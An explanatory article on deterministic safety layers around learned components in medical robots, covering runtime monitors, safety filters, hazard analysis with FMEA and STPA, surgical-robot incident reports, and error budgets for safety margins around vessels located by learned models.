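# Deterministic safety layers around AI components in medical robots

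## What a safety layer around a learned robot controller is

In medical robotics, a safety layer is the simple, predictable software and hardware between a robot's learned component and the patient. A learned component is any part of the robot's software whose behaviour comes from training data. It may be an image model that outlines a blood vessel, or it may be a policy, which is the function that turns what the robot senses into its next movement command. Nobody can prove that such a component never errs, so engineers surround it with checks on each command, fixed limits, a simpler controller in reserve and a hardware stop, all of which they can analyse. Outside medicine, this approach is often called run-time assurance.

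The idea also applies to unreliable controllers that are not learned, including people. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) opens with a student F-16 pilot who passed out in a hard turn in May 2016. The jet dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A collision-avoidance system then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system worked without any model of why the pilot was flying at the ground. Because the design does not depend on where a command comes from, it is attractive for neural networks too.

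### Medical robots and their learned parts

With most surgical robots, the surgeon makes all the decisions. On the da Vinci, the best-known system, a surgeon controls the camera and instruments from a console. A few robots carry out a planned action by themselves while the surgeon watches. The TSolution One mills bone for knee and hip implants, and the AquaBeam removes prostate tissue with a jet of water. Headlines can make a robot sound more autonomous than it is. *US scientists use Chinese humanoid robot to carry out keyhole surgery* (Shi, 2026) reports that human surgeons remotely controlled the humanoid robot that removed a pig's gallbladder in 2026.

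Learned components in medical robots find anatomy in images, help with registration (aligning a scan of the patient with the robot's own coordinates), and track instruments. ScoPilot, a feature of Moon Surgical's Maestro robot, makes the camera follow the tip of whichever instrument the surgeon selects, according to the trade site Surgical Robotics Technology. The summary of its US clearance, hosted by Innolitics, lists tests of the tip tracking, the safety limits, and the response to malformed video, so a commercial product already pairs a learned component with fixed checks.

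The third kind of work, choosing the movements themselves, is still at the research stage. In hospitals, a person usually turns the model's advice into robot motion. Cho, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Mini-review on human-centered assurance in robot-assisted orthopedics and neurosurgery*, found that current systems largely keep AI advice separate from robot motion, and that the surgeon has to translate an AI suggestion into a robot command. The surgeon therefore does much of a safety layer's job by checking each command. A policy that drives the instrument directly removes that check, so something else has to provide it.

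Surgeons and engineers grade robots by how much they do on their own. The usual scale, which *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* credits to Yang and colleagues, has six levels:

- Level 0: no autonomy.
- Level 1, robot assistance: the surgeon controls the robot continuously.
- Level 2, task autonomy: the robot carries out a preprogrammed action for one specific task.
- Level 3, conditional autonomy: the robot draws up a plan for the individual patient and executes it once the surgeon has approved it.
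- Level 4, high autonomy: the robot performs a procedure with little human intervention.
- Level 5, full autonomy: no human takes part.

Most clinical robots are near the bottom of the autonomy scale. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, graded 49 robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between 2015 and 2023. They put 42 at Level 1, four at Level 2, three at Level 3 and none higher. Some of these grades are debatable. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, place robotic bone milling at Level 4, whereas Lee and colleagues place it at Level 3.

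A robot's level of autonomy measures how much the machine does, whether or not it learned to do it. Bone milling, for example, is highly autonomous but follows a program. Only two of the 49 robots had FDA-recognised machine learning, and it helped with tasks such as registration, camera control and measurement.

Research systems reach higher levels of autonomy, but on phantoms and dead tissue. A policy that picks up a needle unaided operates at roughly Level 2, except that it was trained rather than programmed. Systems that combine many such steps are approaching Levels 3 and 4. *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes one of them, SRT-H from Johns Hopkins University. It learned from videos of surgeons and completed a 17-task gallbladder procedure on all eight organs it was tested on, each outside the body.

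### Why testing does not settle the matter

Testing alone can't establish that a learned policy is safe, partly because ruling out rare failures takes too many runs. A system that fails three times in ten would still get through eight cases without a failure about 6% of the time, so eight successes out of eight are not conclusive. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a thousand, with 95% confidence, takes about 3,000 consecutive runs without a failure. Hobbs and colleagues note that commercial aviation uses a threshold of one in a billion flight hours for failures it treats as extremely improbable, and no test programme could fly long enough to show that. Improving the policy makes testing harder, because rarer failures take longer to find.

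Those 3,000 runs would also be evidence only about conditions like the ones in the test. In *Open-H-Embodiment*, Nelson, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained several policies to suture a silicone pad with the da Vinci Research Kit (dVRK), a research version of the da Vinci, then tested them with different lighting and a wound shape absent from training. Their strongest policy, GR00T-H, fell from about 73% to 54% success, averaged over three groups of suturing steps, and an older type of policy fell from about 50% to 5%.

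A test result can become outdated even if neither the task nor the software changes. During the same evaluation, the instruments wore, replacement cameras had slightly different optics, and the older policy did worse than in its originally published results. Retraining produces a different function, so the count of failure-free runs starts again from zero.

Some events never appear in the tests. Nelson and colleagues state that their policy cannot detect torn tissue, a failed instrument or a patient who moves. Mathematical verification before use would help, but it mostly cannot yet cover the whole of a realistic learned system. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) concludes that neither design, testing nor verification can guarantee that a system will encounter only behaviours foreseen before deployment, and proposes a layer that acts while the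 system runs.

Testing is still useful. Hobbs and colleagues insist that run-time assurance adds to confidence in the main controller and does not replace it.

### The path of one command

In a simple example, a learned policy moves an instrument tip towards a needle near a blood vessel. The shortest path passes too close to the vessel, so an engineer or surgeon has marked a no-go zone, which the tip must not enter, around the vessel. Any numbers given for this example are illustrative.

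Hu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *SSP*, built a very similar setup on a dVRK, with a virtual sphere or cylinder between the instrument and the needle as the zone to avoid. Without a safety filter, their policy took the direct route and entered the zone in all ten trials. With a filter on its output, the same policy went around the zone every time.

Many times a second, a command travels along this path:

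```
sensors → learned component → runtime monitor → safety filter → motors
                                     ↓                ↑
                                    fallback controller
```

Joint sensors give the position of the tip, and the camera images the needle and the tissue around it. The learned component uses this data to compute a desired command, such as a velocity that points straight at the needle.

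Next, the runtime monitor checks predefined conditions, such as whether a new camera image has arrived in time, whether the scene resembles the training data or is out of distribution, and whether the position of the instrument's tip agrees with its last movement. If a condition fails, the monitor raises an alarm and the fallback controller takes over. The fallback is either a much simpler controller or a fixed action, such as holding still or backing the instrument out the way it came. The best-known design for this switch is the Simplex architecture.

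The safety filter instead handles commands that look normal but would carry the tip into the no-go zone. Hobbs and colleagues describe it as a function that takes the robot's state, *x*, and the desired command, *u*<sub>des</sub>, and returns the actual command, *u*<sub>act</sub>. The actual command must keep the robot within its limits and, subject to that, be as close to *u*<sub>des</sub> as possible. Far from the vessel, the two commands are identical. Near the edge of the zone, the filter removes the part of the velocity that points inwards and leaves the rest, so the tip slides along the boundary. Virtual fixtures and control barrier functions are two established ways to do this.

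The filtered commands go to the motors, which have their own limits and a stop that works without the software. In the arrangement shown here, the fallback controller's commands also pass through the filter, because an instrument can hit a vessel while retreating.

Real designs divide the work differently. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), for example, treats the monitor as part of the filter. The monitor computes a single safety margin, and the filter intervenes when that margin drops too low.

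The filter's safe set, meaning the positions, speeds and forces the robot is allowed to have, must also leave out states from which the robot can no longer stop in time. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but no command can prevent the crash. The permitted speed of the instrument tip towards the vessel therefore falls as the tip gets closer.

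### What "deterministic" means

A deterministic layer always returns the same output for the same input, and it does so within a known time.

Learned policies often don't produce the same output every time they receive the same input. For example, one policy that Hu and colleagues tried, a diffusion policy, starts each action from random noise and refines it step by step, so two runs from the same position can produce different movements. A deterministic filter always responds to a given input in the same way, so a single test shows how it will handle that input in the future.

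The time limit matters because a correction that arrives after the tip has reached the vessel is useless. In one simulated needle-picking task, Hu and colleagues measured an average computing time of 2.3 milliseconds without the filter and 5.0 milliseconds with it. This is encouraging, but the layer has to meet its deadline even on the slowest cycle, and an average doesn't show how long that cycle takes.

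A neural network with fixed weights and no random sampling can also be deterministic. A safety layer differs in practice because engineers can keep it small enough to reason about all its inputs at once, which is seldom possible for a large network. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a safety mechanism is generally easier to verify because it has no performance goals to meet, and that its verification still holds when someone replaces the main controller. This avoids a lot of repeated work when developers retrain a policy every few months.

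Some published designs include learned parts in the safety layer. *RoboAssist* (2026) describes a humanoid surgical assistant that slows as it nears a protected region around the surgeon, with its commanded velocity reaching zero at the boundary. A separate supervisor compares the robot's joint and motion readings with fixed thresholds. Both mechanisms are rules in the sense used here. During close handovers of instruments, however, the robot relies on a vision-language model, a learned system that interprets images and text, to judge whether the human and the robot are safely placed. Because this safety monitor is learned, it needs safeguards too.

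A deterministic filter can still be wrong. If someone has drawn the no-go zone a few millimetres to one side of the vessel, the filter will let the tip into the vessel every time. A wrong sign in the code would steer the tip towards the vessel just as consistently. The inputs can also be wrong. When an image model supplies the vessel's position, that position is a learned estimate, and the filter's exact calculation does not correct errors in it.

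### Three claims that need separate evidence

Calling a robot "safe" can mean that it stays within its stated limits, that those limits are set correctly, or that the operation succeeds. A safety layer directly addresses the first. It can support the other two, but evidence for any one of these is not evidence for the others.

Even the first claim is conditional. Hu and colleagues prove that their filter keeps the tip out of the zone if the tip starts outside it and if the errors of the filter's motion model, itself a learned network, stay within a measured bound. On the real robot, the filtered policy had no violations in ten trials, a small number by the arithmetic above. In a simulated task that only required reaching for the needle, with a cylindrical zone in the way, the filter cut the diffusion policy's violations from 58% of runs to 12%. In the runs that still had violations, some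 assumption of the proof did not hold. Hobbs and colleagues state the general rule that guarantees derived from a model no longer apply when the real system departs significantly from it.

The second claim is about anatomy, and the filter cannot check it. Hu and colleagues placed their zones by hand and left detecting them from images to future work. In a patient, a person or a system has to find the vessel and express its position in the robot's coordinates. Cho and colleagues note that virtual boundaries protect critical structures only if the registration is accurate, and that current robots typically carry out their plans without independently checking that it is. Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system was built right, from validation, which checks that it is the right system. A filter can pass verification and still fail to protect the vessel because its zone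 is on the tissue beside the vessel.

The third claim can fail even when the first holds almost completely. In the simulated needle-picking task with a cylindrical zone, the filter reduced the diffusion policy's violations from 100% of runs to 5%, but only 12% of runs picked up and delivered the needle without a violation. In the other 83%, the instrument stayed out of the zone but did not complete the task. A different learned policy behind the same filter succeeded in 87% of runs, with no violations, so the filter alone does not explain the failures.

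A filter also cannot supply skill that the policy lacks. A robot that never moved would stay within its limits but fail its task. In *SurgVLA-Bench*, Sun, He and colleagues (2026) adapted four general-purpose robot models to simulated surgery. None of them picked up a needle in more than 10% of attempts, mainly because they never learned to rotate the gripper to suit the needle's thin, curved shape.

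## Choosing the limits from hazards and incident records

A safety filter enforces whatever limits its designers give it. They usually choose these limits by starting from harm to the patient and working back to something the robot can measure. Engineers call this hazard analysis, and manufacturers are expected to do it under ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices.

### From harm to a threshold

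For the instrument tip that moves towards a needle near a blood vessel, the analysis has five steps:

1. Harm: the patient bleeds because the instrument has cut the vessel.
2. Hazardous situation: the tip is so close to the vessel, and approaching it so fast, that the robot cannot stop in time.
3. Unsafe command: a velocity towards the vessel that creates this situation or makes it worse.
4. Measurable quantity: the distance from the tip to the vessel, together with the part of the tip's velocity that points at the vessel.
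5. Threshold: the shortest distance at which the robot may still be moving at a given speed.

The threshold depends on the robot's stopping distance. If the tip approaches at speed *v*, the system takes time *t* to react, and the motors then slow the tip at a rate *a*, it travels *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) before it stops. With a reaction time of 20 milliseconds and a deceleration of 500 mm/s² (both illustrative), a tip moving at 20 mm/s needs 0.8 mm to stop, and one moving at 10 mm/s needs 0.3 mm. The limit is therefore a curve that gives the minimum distance for each speed. A real limit also needs a margin for error in the vessel's estimated position, and that margin may well be larger than the stopping distance.

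*Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) works through a similar chain for a warehouse robot that uses a neural network to find people. The harm is an injured worker, and the hazard is a robot moving at speed near a person. The resulting speed limits are 1.0 m/s within two metres of a person and 0.5 m/s within one metre. When the robot detects a person inside its braking distance, the stop command must also follow within 100 milliseconds in 95% of cases and within 150 milliseconds in all cases.

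Negri's speed limits don't protect a person the network fails to detect. The proposal therefore requires the network to detect at least 98% of hazards across 50,000 test scenarios. This is a statistical target, and no filter can enforce it while the robot runs. In March 2026 the framework was still a proposal, and field trials were still to come.

### Finding unsafe commands when nothing has broken

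The traditional method is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). A team goes through the parts of a machine, or the steps of a procedure, and asks how each could fail and what would follow. It then scores every failure from one to ten for how often it happens, how severe it is and how hard it is to detect, and multiplies the scores to rank the failures. On a surgical arm, this identifies slipping cables, faulty joint sensors and dead cameras.

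FMEA works less well for a learned policy. If the policy steers the tip toward the vessel because the lighting has changed, no part has failed. Nobody can list in advance all the inputs that would have this effect.

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson of MIT, treats an accident as a failure of control. The team lists the harms and hazards, diagrams who or what controls what, and then works out when each command would be dangerous. It looks for causes afterwards, so the analysis can start before anyone understands why a policy might go wrong. *RL-STPA* (2026), which applies the method to policies trained by trial and reward, points out that the standard steps map clearly onto engineered components but need reinterpreting for trained ones.

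Yamaguchi and Thomas (2019), in *A system safety approach for tomographic treatment*, list four ways in which a command can be unsafe. Applied to the running example, they lead to four different checks:

| How the command is unsafe | In the running example | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The controller sends no stop command as the tip comes within its stopping distance | Distance against speed |
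| Given when dangerous | The policy commands movement towards the vessel from the edge of the no-go zone | Direction of the commanded velocity |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The arm retracts while the gripper still holds tissue | Gripper open before retraction |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The last velocity command stays in force after the camera image freezes | Age of the latest image |

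Only two of these checks need to know where the vessel is.

Yamaguchi and Thomas compared FMEA and STPA on TomoTherapy, a radiotherapy machine whose beam circles the patient. An earlier FMEA by another team had listed treating the wrong patient as a risk and given "lack of attention" as the cause, which mostly suggests telling staff to be more careful. STPA produced five scenarios for the same mistake. In one, the intercom connects to the wrong room and a patient with a similar-sounding name answers "yes". In another, nobody tells the operator about a late change to the schedule. These scenarios suggest checks that a program can make, such as keeping the machine locked until the patient's wristband matches the treatment file.

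This comparison doesn't show that STPA is better in general, because different teams did the two analyses, the FMEA concentrated on human error in the clinical process, and Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* concludes that the methods focus on different aspects of risk and can find different causes. For a robot with a learned policy, FMEA seems sensible for the hardware and STPA for the commands.

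STPA has also exposed timing hazards in a robot that touches patients. In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) analysed MammoBot. This two-armed prototype holds people with weak upper bodies in position for a breast X-ray, when radiation keeps staff from doing so. Many of the hazards came from people acting too early or misreading the state of the system. For example, a radiographer might trigger the X-ray before the patient's posture is stable. The team turned these hazards into conditions that keep the X-ray locked until the posture is stable, the robot's arms are still, the patient has agreed and the radiographer has confirmed. The analysis used a model of the workflow, so there is no clinical evidence yet that the conditions prevent harm.

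In *Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems*, Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues (2015) applied STPA to RAVEN II, a research robot that a surgeon controls from a console. They found that a motor command is potentially unsafe when it specifies a joint position far from the present one, when the two instrument tips are about to collide, or when the software is in a stopped state but the hardware controller has released the brakes. A program can check all three conditions by comparing values inside the robot, without an image of the patient.

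The team then inserted faults into the software to test the robot's existing safety mechanism, which mainly limited motor current. The mechanism detected nine of 23 scenarios with corrupted console inputs or control calculations and stopped the robot. Six others caused unintended movement, a collision or broken cables. The limit on motor current did not cover several of the hazards from the analysis.

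### Hazards that limits can and cannot express

Many physical hazards come down to one of five quantities:

| Quantity | Hazard | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The tip enters the no-go zone around a vessel | Minimum distance from the vessel |
| Speed | The arm jumps after a sudden change in its motor command | Maximum speed, and maximum change from one command to the next |
| Force | A gripper crushes the tissue it is holding | Maximum grip force |
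| Energy delivered | A radiotherapy beam stays on after the prescribed dose | Beam off once the measured dose reaches the prescription |
| Time without a valid signal | The arm keeps moving on an old camera image | Stop when the latest image exceeds a set age |

Each limit needs a reliable measurement, so a force limit is useless on an instrument that cannot sense or estimate force. A limit may also address only part of a hazard. *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy* lists the wrong dose to the tumour separately from the wrong dose to healthy organs. Cutting off the beam prevents overdoses like those delivered by the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine in the 1980s, but it cannot correct an underdose to the tumour.

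Some hazards have no measurable quantity to limit. To remove a gallbladder, a surgeon clips and cuts the cystic duct, which connects the gallbladder to the main bile duct. The two ducts lie close together and can look alike. A robot that clips the wrong one may move to the commanded position at normal speed and close the clip with normal force, so every reading stays within its limit. Human surgeons also make this kind of mistake. *Research on adverse event classification algorithm of da Vinci surgical robot* includes an FDA report of a patient who died after the surgeon misidentified the anatomy and cut an artery.

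Leaving part of a tumour behind is even harder to prevent, because the harm comes from a cut the robot did not make. A filter that only blocks movements cannot make that cut, and a large no-go zone beside the tumour could worsen the problem. Often nobody knows that some tumour remains until a pathologist examines the removed tissue or the cancer returns.

A team can still add a check around a decision that the robot cannot evaluate. It could keep the clip applier locked until the surgeon confirms which duct is in the jaws, much as the radiotherapy machine stays locked until the wristband is scanned. The lock ensures that somebody has confirmed the choice, though the choice may still be wrong. The team could also set a no-go zone around the main bile duct, so that the program only has to check the instrument's position, but this works only if the duct has been located correctly.

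### What reports from robotic surgery show

Hazard analysis depends on what the analysts can imagine, and incident reports can show them what they have missed. Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues (2015), in *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, searched MAUDE, the FDA's public database of device reports, for 2000 to 2013. They found 10,624 reports about surgical robots, including 144 deaths and 1,391 injuries. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, a 2026 review, still describes this as the most comprehensive data available. The study predates learned policies in surgery, so it mainly concerns hardware, conventional software and the people using them.

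The counts below come from the study. The last column is an inference from its descriptions of the malfunctions.

| Malfunction | Reports | Injuries | Deaths | Could a limit check have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken or burnt pieces falling into the patient | 1,557 | 119 | 1 | Rarely; a force limit might prevent some breakages |
| Electrical arcing, or burns and holes in tip covers | 1,111 | 193 | 0 | No motion limit could; an electrical check might catch some |
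| Unintended operation of instruments | 1,078 | 52 | 2 | Yes, where a bad command caused the movement |
| System errors | 536 | 23 | 1 | In many cases a built-in check did |
| Video and imaging problems | 275 | 18 | 0 | Lost video, yes; a blurred image is harder |

Some reports belong to more than one category, and another 5,026 describe other malfunctions, mostly broken parts.

A safety filter can help most with unintended operation. In one heart bypass operation, an instrument felt stuck, then jumped forward and punctured an artery. In a separate case, an arm jumped and its forceps cut the patient's mammary artery. A limit on speed, or on the gap between the commanded and present positions, would shorten such a jump if it began as a bad command. It would not help if a cable snapped between the motor and the instrument. Of the 1,078 reports, 400 involved broken components such as cables,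 tubes and wires.

The system errors show that clinical robots already had deterministic checks. The da Vinci's most common error codes meant that the readings from two sensors on the same joint differed by more than a set tolerance. Other codes meant that a motor had not moved as expected or a message had not arrived in time.

These checks interrupted operations. In the 536 reports of system errors, surgical teams switched to a non-robotic technique 330 times and postponed the operation 133 times. This is why the RAVEN II analysis counts a robot becoming unavailable during surgery as a hazard. Setting the thresholds too tight will cause more of these interruptions.

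Later reports still include many mechanical and electrical failures. *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* (Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues, 2024) found that hardware failure accounted for 304 of 546 events in robotic hip replacement. *Retention of a Detached Robotic Scissors Tip Cover in the Abdominal Wall* describes a recent case in which an insulating cover came off an instrument and stayed in the patient. Limits on the robot's movement would not obviously have prevented it.

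Two notices from 2026 involve quantities that are easier to monitor, although few details are public. *J&J Power Failures, FDA Data Rules, and Top QMSR Hot Spots* (2026), from the trade newsletter Synaptic Digest, covers a Johnson & Johnson safety notice about unexpected power shutdowns of unknown cause in a surgical robot. A voltage check could detect a failing supply and apply the brakes, but the surgeon would still have to finish without the robot. The newsletter also reports a recall of an Olympus insufflator, the machine that inflates the abdomen with gas, and attributes the excess pressure to a software algorithm. Pressure is well suited to a separate limit because one sensor can measure it independently of the algorithm.

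### Cuts beyond the boundary and warnings that never came

Orthopaedic robots are the closest clinical test of position limits, because some of them stop the surgeon from cutting outside a planned region. *Failure modes of robotic-assisted arthroplasty platforms in Australia* (Rowe and Rowe, 2026) reviews 140 reports made to the Australian regulator from 2012 to 2025. Nine of the 45 reports about the MAKO robot described cuts beyond the planned limits. In the example given, the cuts were 1.5 to 3 mm too deep even though the robot's boundary was active.

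The reports do not establish the cause. One possibility is a registration error, which would put the boundary in the wrong place. A second check that used the same coordinates would miss this error. Measuring the bone after a cut could reveal it, as happened with another robot, the ROSA, when a cut planned at 9.5 mm measured 13 mm.

Rowe and Rowe also found 11 reports, all from early 2025, that the NAVIO/Cori system failed to warn surgeons when a planned cut would notch the front of the thigh bone. Such a notch raises the risk of a later fracture. Only one report mentions a consequence during surgery, a deep cut that the surgeon smoothed by hand. Software can check for this hazard, but in this case the check itself was faulty, so a hazard analysis has to include the safety layer, with "no alarm when needed" as one of the unsafe outcomes.

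### Reports of harm with AI-assisted navigation

The best-known allegations about AI in surgery concern TruDi, a system that shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head but does not move the instruments. Acclarent, which says it distributed the system but did not design or make it, announced in 2021 that the software would start using machine learning. The new feature identifies parts of the anatomy and calculates a path between two points that the surgeon chooses.

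Reuters, in *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), counted reports to the FDA before and after the change. In about three years before it, there were seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. Afterwards there were at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. In most of the injury reports, the system allegedly misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were. The reported injuries include a punctured skull base, a leak of the fluid around the brain, and two strokes after damage to a major artery.

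The two patients who had strokes are suing in Texas and allege that the AI contributed. One of them also claims that Acclarent accepted 80% accuracy as a goal for some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations, and its current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says there is no credible evidence of a causal link. Reuters could not verify the claims, and both cases were still open when it published its report in February 2026.

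There is no finding that the AI caused any of these injuries. The rise from eight reports to more than 100 is a reason to investigate, but Reuters gives no count of operations before and after the change, so wider use of the system may explain the rise. The causal link is also unclear because Acclarent says the learned feature finds anatomy and plans paths, whereas most of the injury reports concern the position of the instrument, which a navigation system can get wrong without any AI.

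A no-go zone around the artery would probably not have helped if the displayed position was wrong, because the zone would have relied on the same position. A better check would be to touch a known landmark with the instrument and not continue if the displayed position differs from the landmark's actual position by more than a set distance.

Recall figures are even less specific. Reuters cites a research letter that linked 60 AI-enabled devices to 182 recalls, 43% of them less than a year after authorisation. That was about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. But the devices are not limited to surgery, and a recall may have nothing to do with the device's AI. Software of any kind caused only 13% of more than 7,100 FDA device recalls from 2014 to 2020, according to Alemzadeh's *Context-Aware Runtime Safety Assurance in Medical Human-Cyber-Physical Systems*.

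### Why reports cannot supply probabilities

Counts of incident reports can be misleading, even when divided by the number of operations. Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues estimated about 550 reports per 100,000 robotic procedures a year between 2004 and 2011, and about 1,000 in 2013. Reports of injury and death stayed near 83 per 100,000 over roughly the same period. The manufacturer had changed its reporting practices in 2012, and publicity about robotic surgery had grown, so the increase may reflect more reporting rather than more danger.

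Under-reporting has the opposite effect, and it affects some events more than others. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries, but a near miss may go unrecorded. When a filter keeps an instrument tip away from a vessel, there is usually nothing to report, so these databases contain the failures of safety layers but very few of their successes.

The cause is often unclear as well. Many of the death reports in the 2000–2013 study contained little or no explanation. The 11 reports about the missing notch warning all concerned one software fault but appeared under four categories, including mechanical failure. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* uses a coding scheme for FDA reports that puts written programs and AI systems in the same top-level category, so that category alone cannot separate a learned component's error from an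 ordinary bug.

Studies that follow every operation do give rates. *Exploring robotic total hysterectomies* reports malfunctions in 3.4% of 295 operations with the Senhance robot and collisions in 7.8%. But a few hundred operations are too few to reveal rare harms, as with test runs of a policy.

When a team sets limits, incident reports are most useful as scenarios for the hazard analysis. The two cases in which a jump injured an artery justify limiting sudden movements, even though nobody knows how often such jumps occur.

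## Setting margins around anatomy located by a learned model

Because a safety filter cannot check that a no-go zone is in the right place, the zone has to be larger than the vessel by a margin that covers the likely error in the vessel's position. That error builds up along a chain of five links:

1. Image: a scan taken before the operation, or a camera image taken during it, shows the anatomy.
2. Segmentation: a learned model marks which parts of the image belong to the vessel.
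3. Registration: software converts the vessel's position into the robot's coordinates.
4. Tip position: the robot calculates where its instrument tip is from sensors on its joints.
5. Tissue movement: the vessel moves after the last update.

The patient's safety depends on the distance between the real tip and the real vessel. A 2 mm error towards the vessel reduces that distance by 2 mm, whatever the source of the error.

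### Measured errors in each link

Segmentation errors are hard to express in millimetres because papers usually report how much the model's outline overlaps an expert's. Most of that overlap comes from the middle of the structure. Vargas, Rossi and Zuluaga point out in *Beyond Morphological Dilation* that an error at the boundary, or a small missed piece, may barely change the score. The model they tested on brain tumours missed at least one separate piece of the tumour in 10% of cases, and at least one piece of the part that takes up contrast dye in 46%.

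Locating anatomy in a camera image also requires estimating its depth. In *Multimodal Image-based Robotic Assistance and Guidance Environment (MIRAGE)* (2026), two learned models reconstructed the surface of a kidney phantom from a pair of images. The better result for the right kidney had an error of 2.15 mm.

Registration software often aligns a scan with the robot by matching a few marker points. The distance left between the matched points is the fit residual. MIRAGE reports average residuals of 1.2 mm for the da Vinci S and Si and 0.9 mm for the newer Xi. Because the software picks the alignment that makes these distances as small as possible, a vessel some way from the markers may be misaligned by more than the residual. The target registration error is more useful because it is measured at a point not used in the alignment.

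Target errors depend heavily on how much of the anatomy is visible:

- *All-in-One Augmented Reality Guided Head and Neck Tumor Resection* (2026) reports median errors of 1.7 mm with markers and 1.8 mm without, and none above 4 mm.
- In *Marker-free deformable registration and fusion for augmented reality-guided positive margin localization* (2026), the median error on the head rose from 2.3 mm to 3.1 mm when drapes hid most of it.
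- *Toward surface-based registration of a virtual preoperative cutting guide onto the mandible* (2026) describes aligning a jawbone by its surface shape. The median error was 4.05 mm with the jaw fully exposed and 7.10 mm with only the teeth exposed, and the worst single error was 12.05 mm.

Errors also tend to grow with distance from the visible surface, as *ARport* (2026) found on a full-size phantom. Small rotations would produce this pattern, because a one-degree rotation moves a point 20 mm from the centre of rotation by 0.3 mm, but a point 100 mm away by 1.7 mm. *System-Level Error Propagation and Tail-Risk Amplification in Reference-Based Robotic Navigation* (Hu, Li and Cao, 2026) simulated navigation by X-ray and found that tilting the reference object by up to two degrees greatly increased both the average and the worst errors, while shifting it sideways made little difference.

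The tip position is hard to measure accurately in cable-driven arms such as the da Vinci's, because the cables stretch and have slack that the joint sensors do not capture. In *SurgCalib*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) aligned the arms of a first-generation dVRK with its camera and still found average tip errors of about 6.0 mm for the left instrument and 4.8 mm for the right. Measured across the image, the errors were only about 2 mm, so most of the error was probably in depth, where someone looking at a single image would hardly notice it.

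Tip errors also change over time. Cui and Rodriguez y Baena (2026), in *On-the-fly hand-eye calibration for the da Vinci surgical robot*, attribute this to worn cables and changing friction, and warn that a calibration learned on one instrument may not suit another of the same type. Their method keeps recalibrating from the camera image. When they simulated a sudden camera movement, the versions that update their estimate gradually needed several images to recover. A safety layer should treat the tip position as unreliable for that long after the camera moves.

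*Efficient Data-driven Joint-level Calibration of Cable-driven Surgical Robots* (2024) cites a neural network that cut the dVRK's tip error from 2.96 mm to 0.65 mm after a 31-minute calibration, but this adds another learned component to the chain. The dVRK's errors may overstate those of new clinical robots, because the latest da Vinci reportedly has digital joint sensors that make it much more accurate (Cui and Rodriguez y Baena).

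There is no standard figure for tissue movement because it depends on the organ, the patient's breathing and how the surgeon handles the tissue. When the system updates the vessel's position continuously, a designer can estimate the movement by multiplying the tissue's highest expected speed by the age of the last update. For example, at an assumed speed of 10 mm/s, tissue travels 2 mm in 200 milliseconds. This estimate doesn't work if the zone comes from a scan taken the day before, in which case the system needs a new measurement.

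### Adding up the errors

Suppose, for illustration, that the errors are 1.5 mm for segmentation (including any error in the image itself), 1.0 mm for registration, 1.0 mm for tip position and 2.0 mm for tissue movement. If all four reduce the distance to the vessel, they add up to 5.5 mm. This is the worst case, provided that no error exceeds its stated size.

Errors seldom all point the same way, so engineers often use the root-sum-square instead:

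√(1.5² + 1.0² + 1.0² + 2.0²) = √8.25 ≈ 2.9 mm

This figure is valid only if the errors are independent and average out to zero, and in surgery both assumptions may fail. Pulling on the liver moves its vessels, changes how they look to the segmentation model and distorts the surface used for registration, so three of the errors can grow together. If every pair of errors had a correlation of 0.5, the combined error would be about 4.4 mm. A registration error also stays much the same until someone repeats the registration, so it doesn't average out during an operation.

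Shared errors sometimes cancel. If one camera sees both the tip and the vessel, an error in the camera's assumed position shifts both measured positions by nearly the same amount, so the distance between them hardly changes. This is a good reason to measure both with the same sensor where possible, although a fault in that sensor then affects both measurements.

If the four inputs are typical (root-mean-square) errors, 2.9 mm is also a typical error, not a limit. With a bell-shaped distribution, the tip would be more than 2.9 mm closer to the vessel than calculated about 16% of the time. Doubling the margin to 5.7 mm would cut this to about 2%. The doubled margin is larger than the supposed worst case of 5.5 mm because errors often exceed their typical size. A budget therefore has to specify whether its inputs are typical errors, 95% limits or true maximums.

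The largest error contributes most to the root-sum-square total. Halving the registration error lowers the total only from 2.9 to 2.7 mm, whereas halving the tissue movement lowers it to 2.3 mm. With a tip error of 6 mm, like that of the left instrument in SurgCalib, the total would be 6.6 mm.

Every millimetre of margin also puts tissue out of reach on all sides of the vessel. The table shows the effect for vessels 4 mm wide, leaving out the stopping distance and the width of the instrument:

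| Assumption about the errors | Margin | Width closed off around one vessel | Space left between two vessels 10 mm apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2.9 mm | 9.8 mm | 4.2 mm |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 4.4 mm | 12.8 mm | 1.2 mm |
| Worst case | 5.5 mm | 15.0 mm | None |

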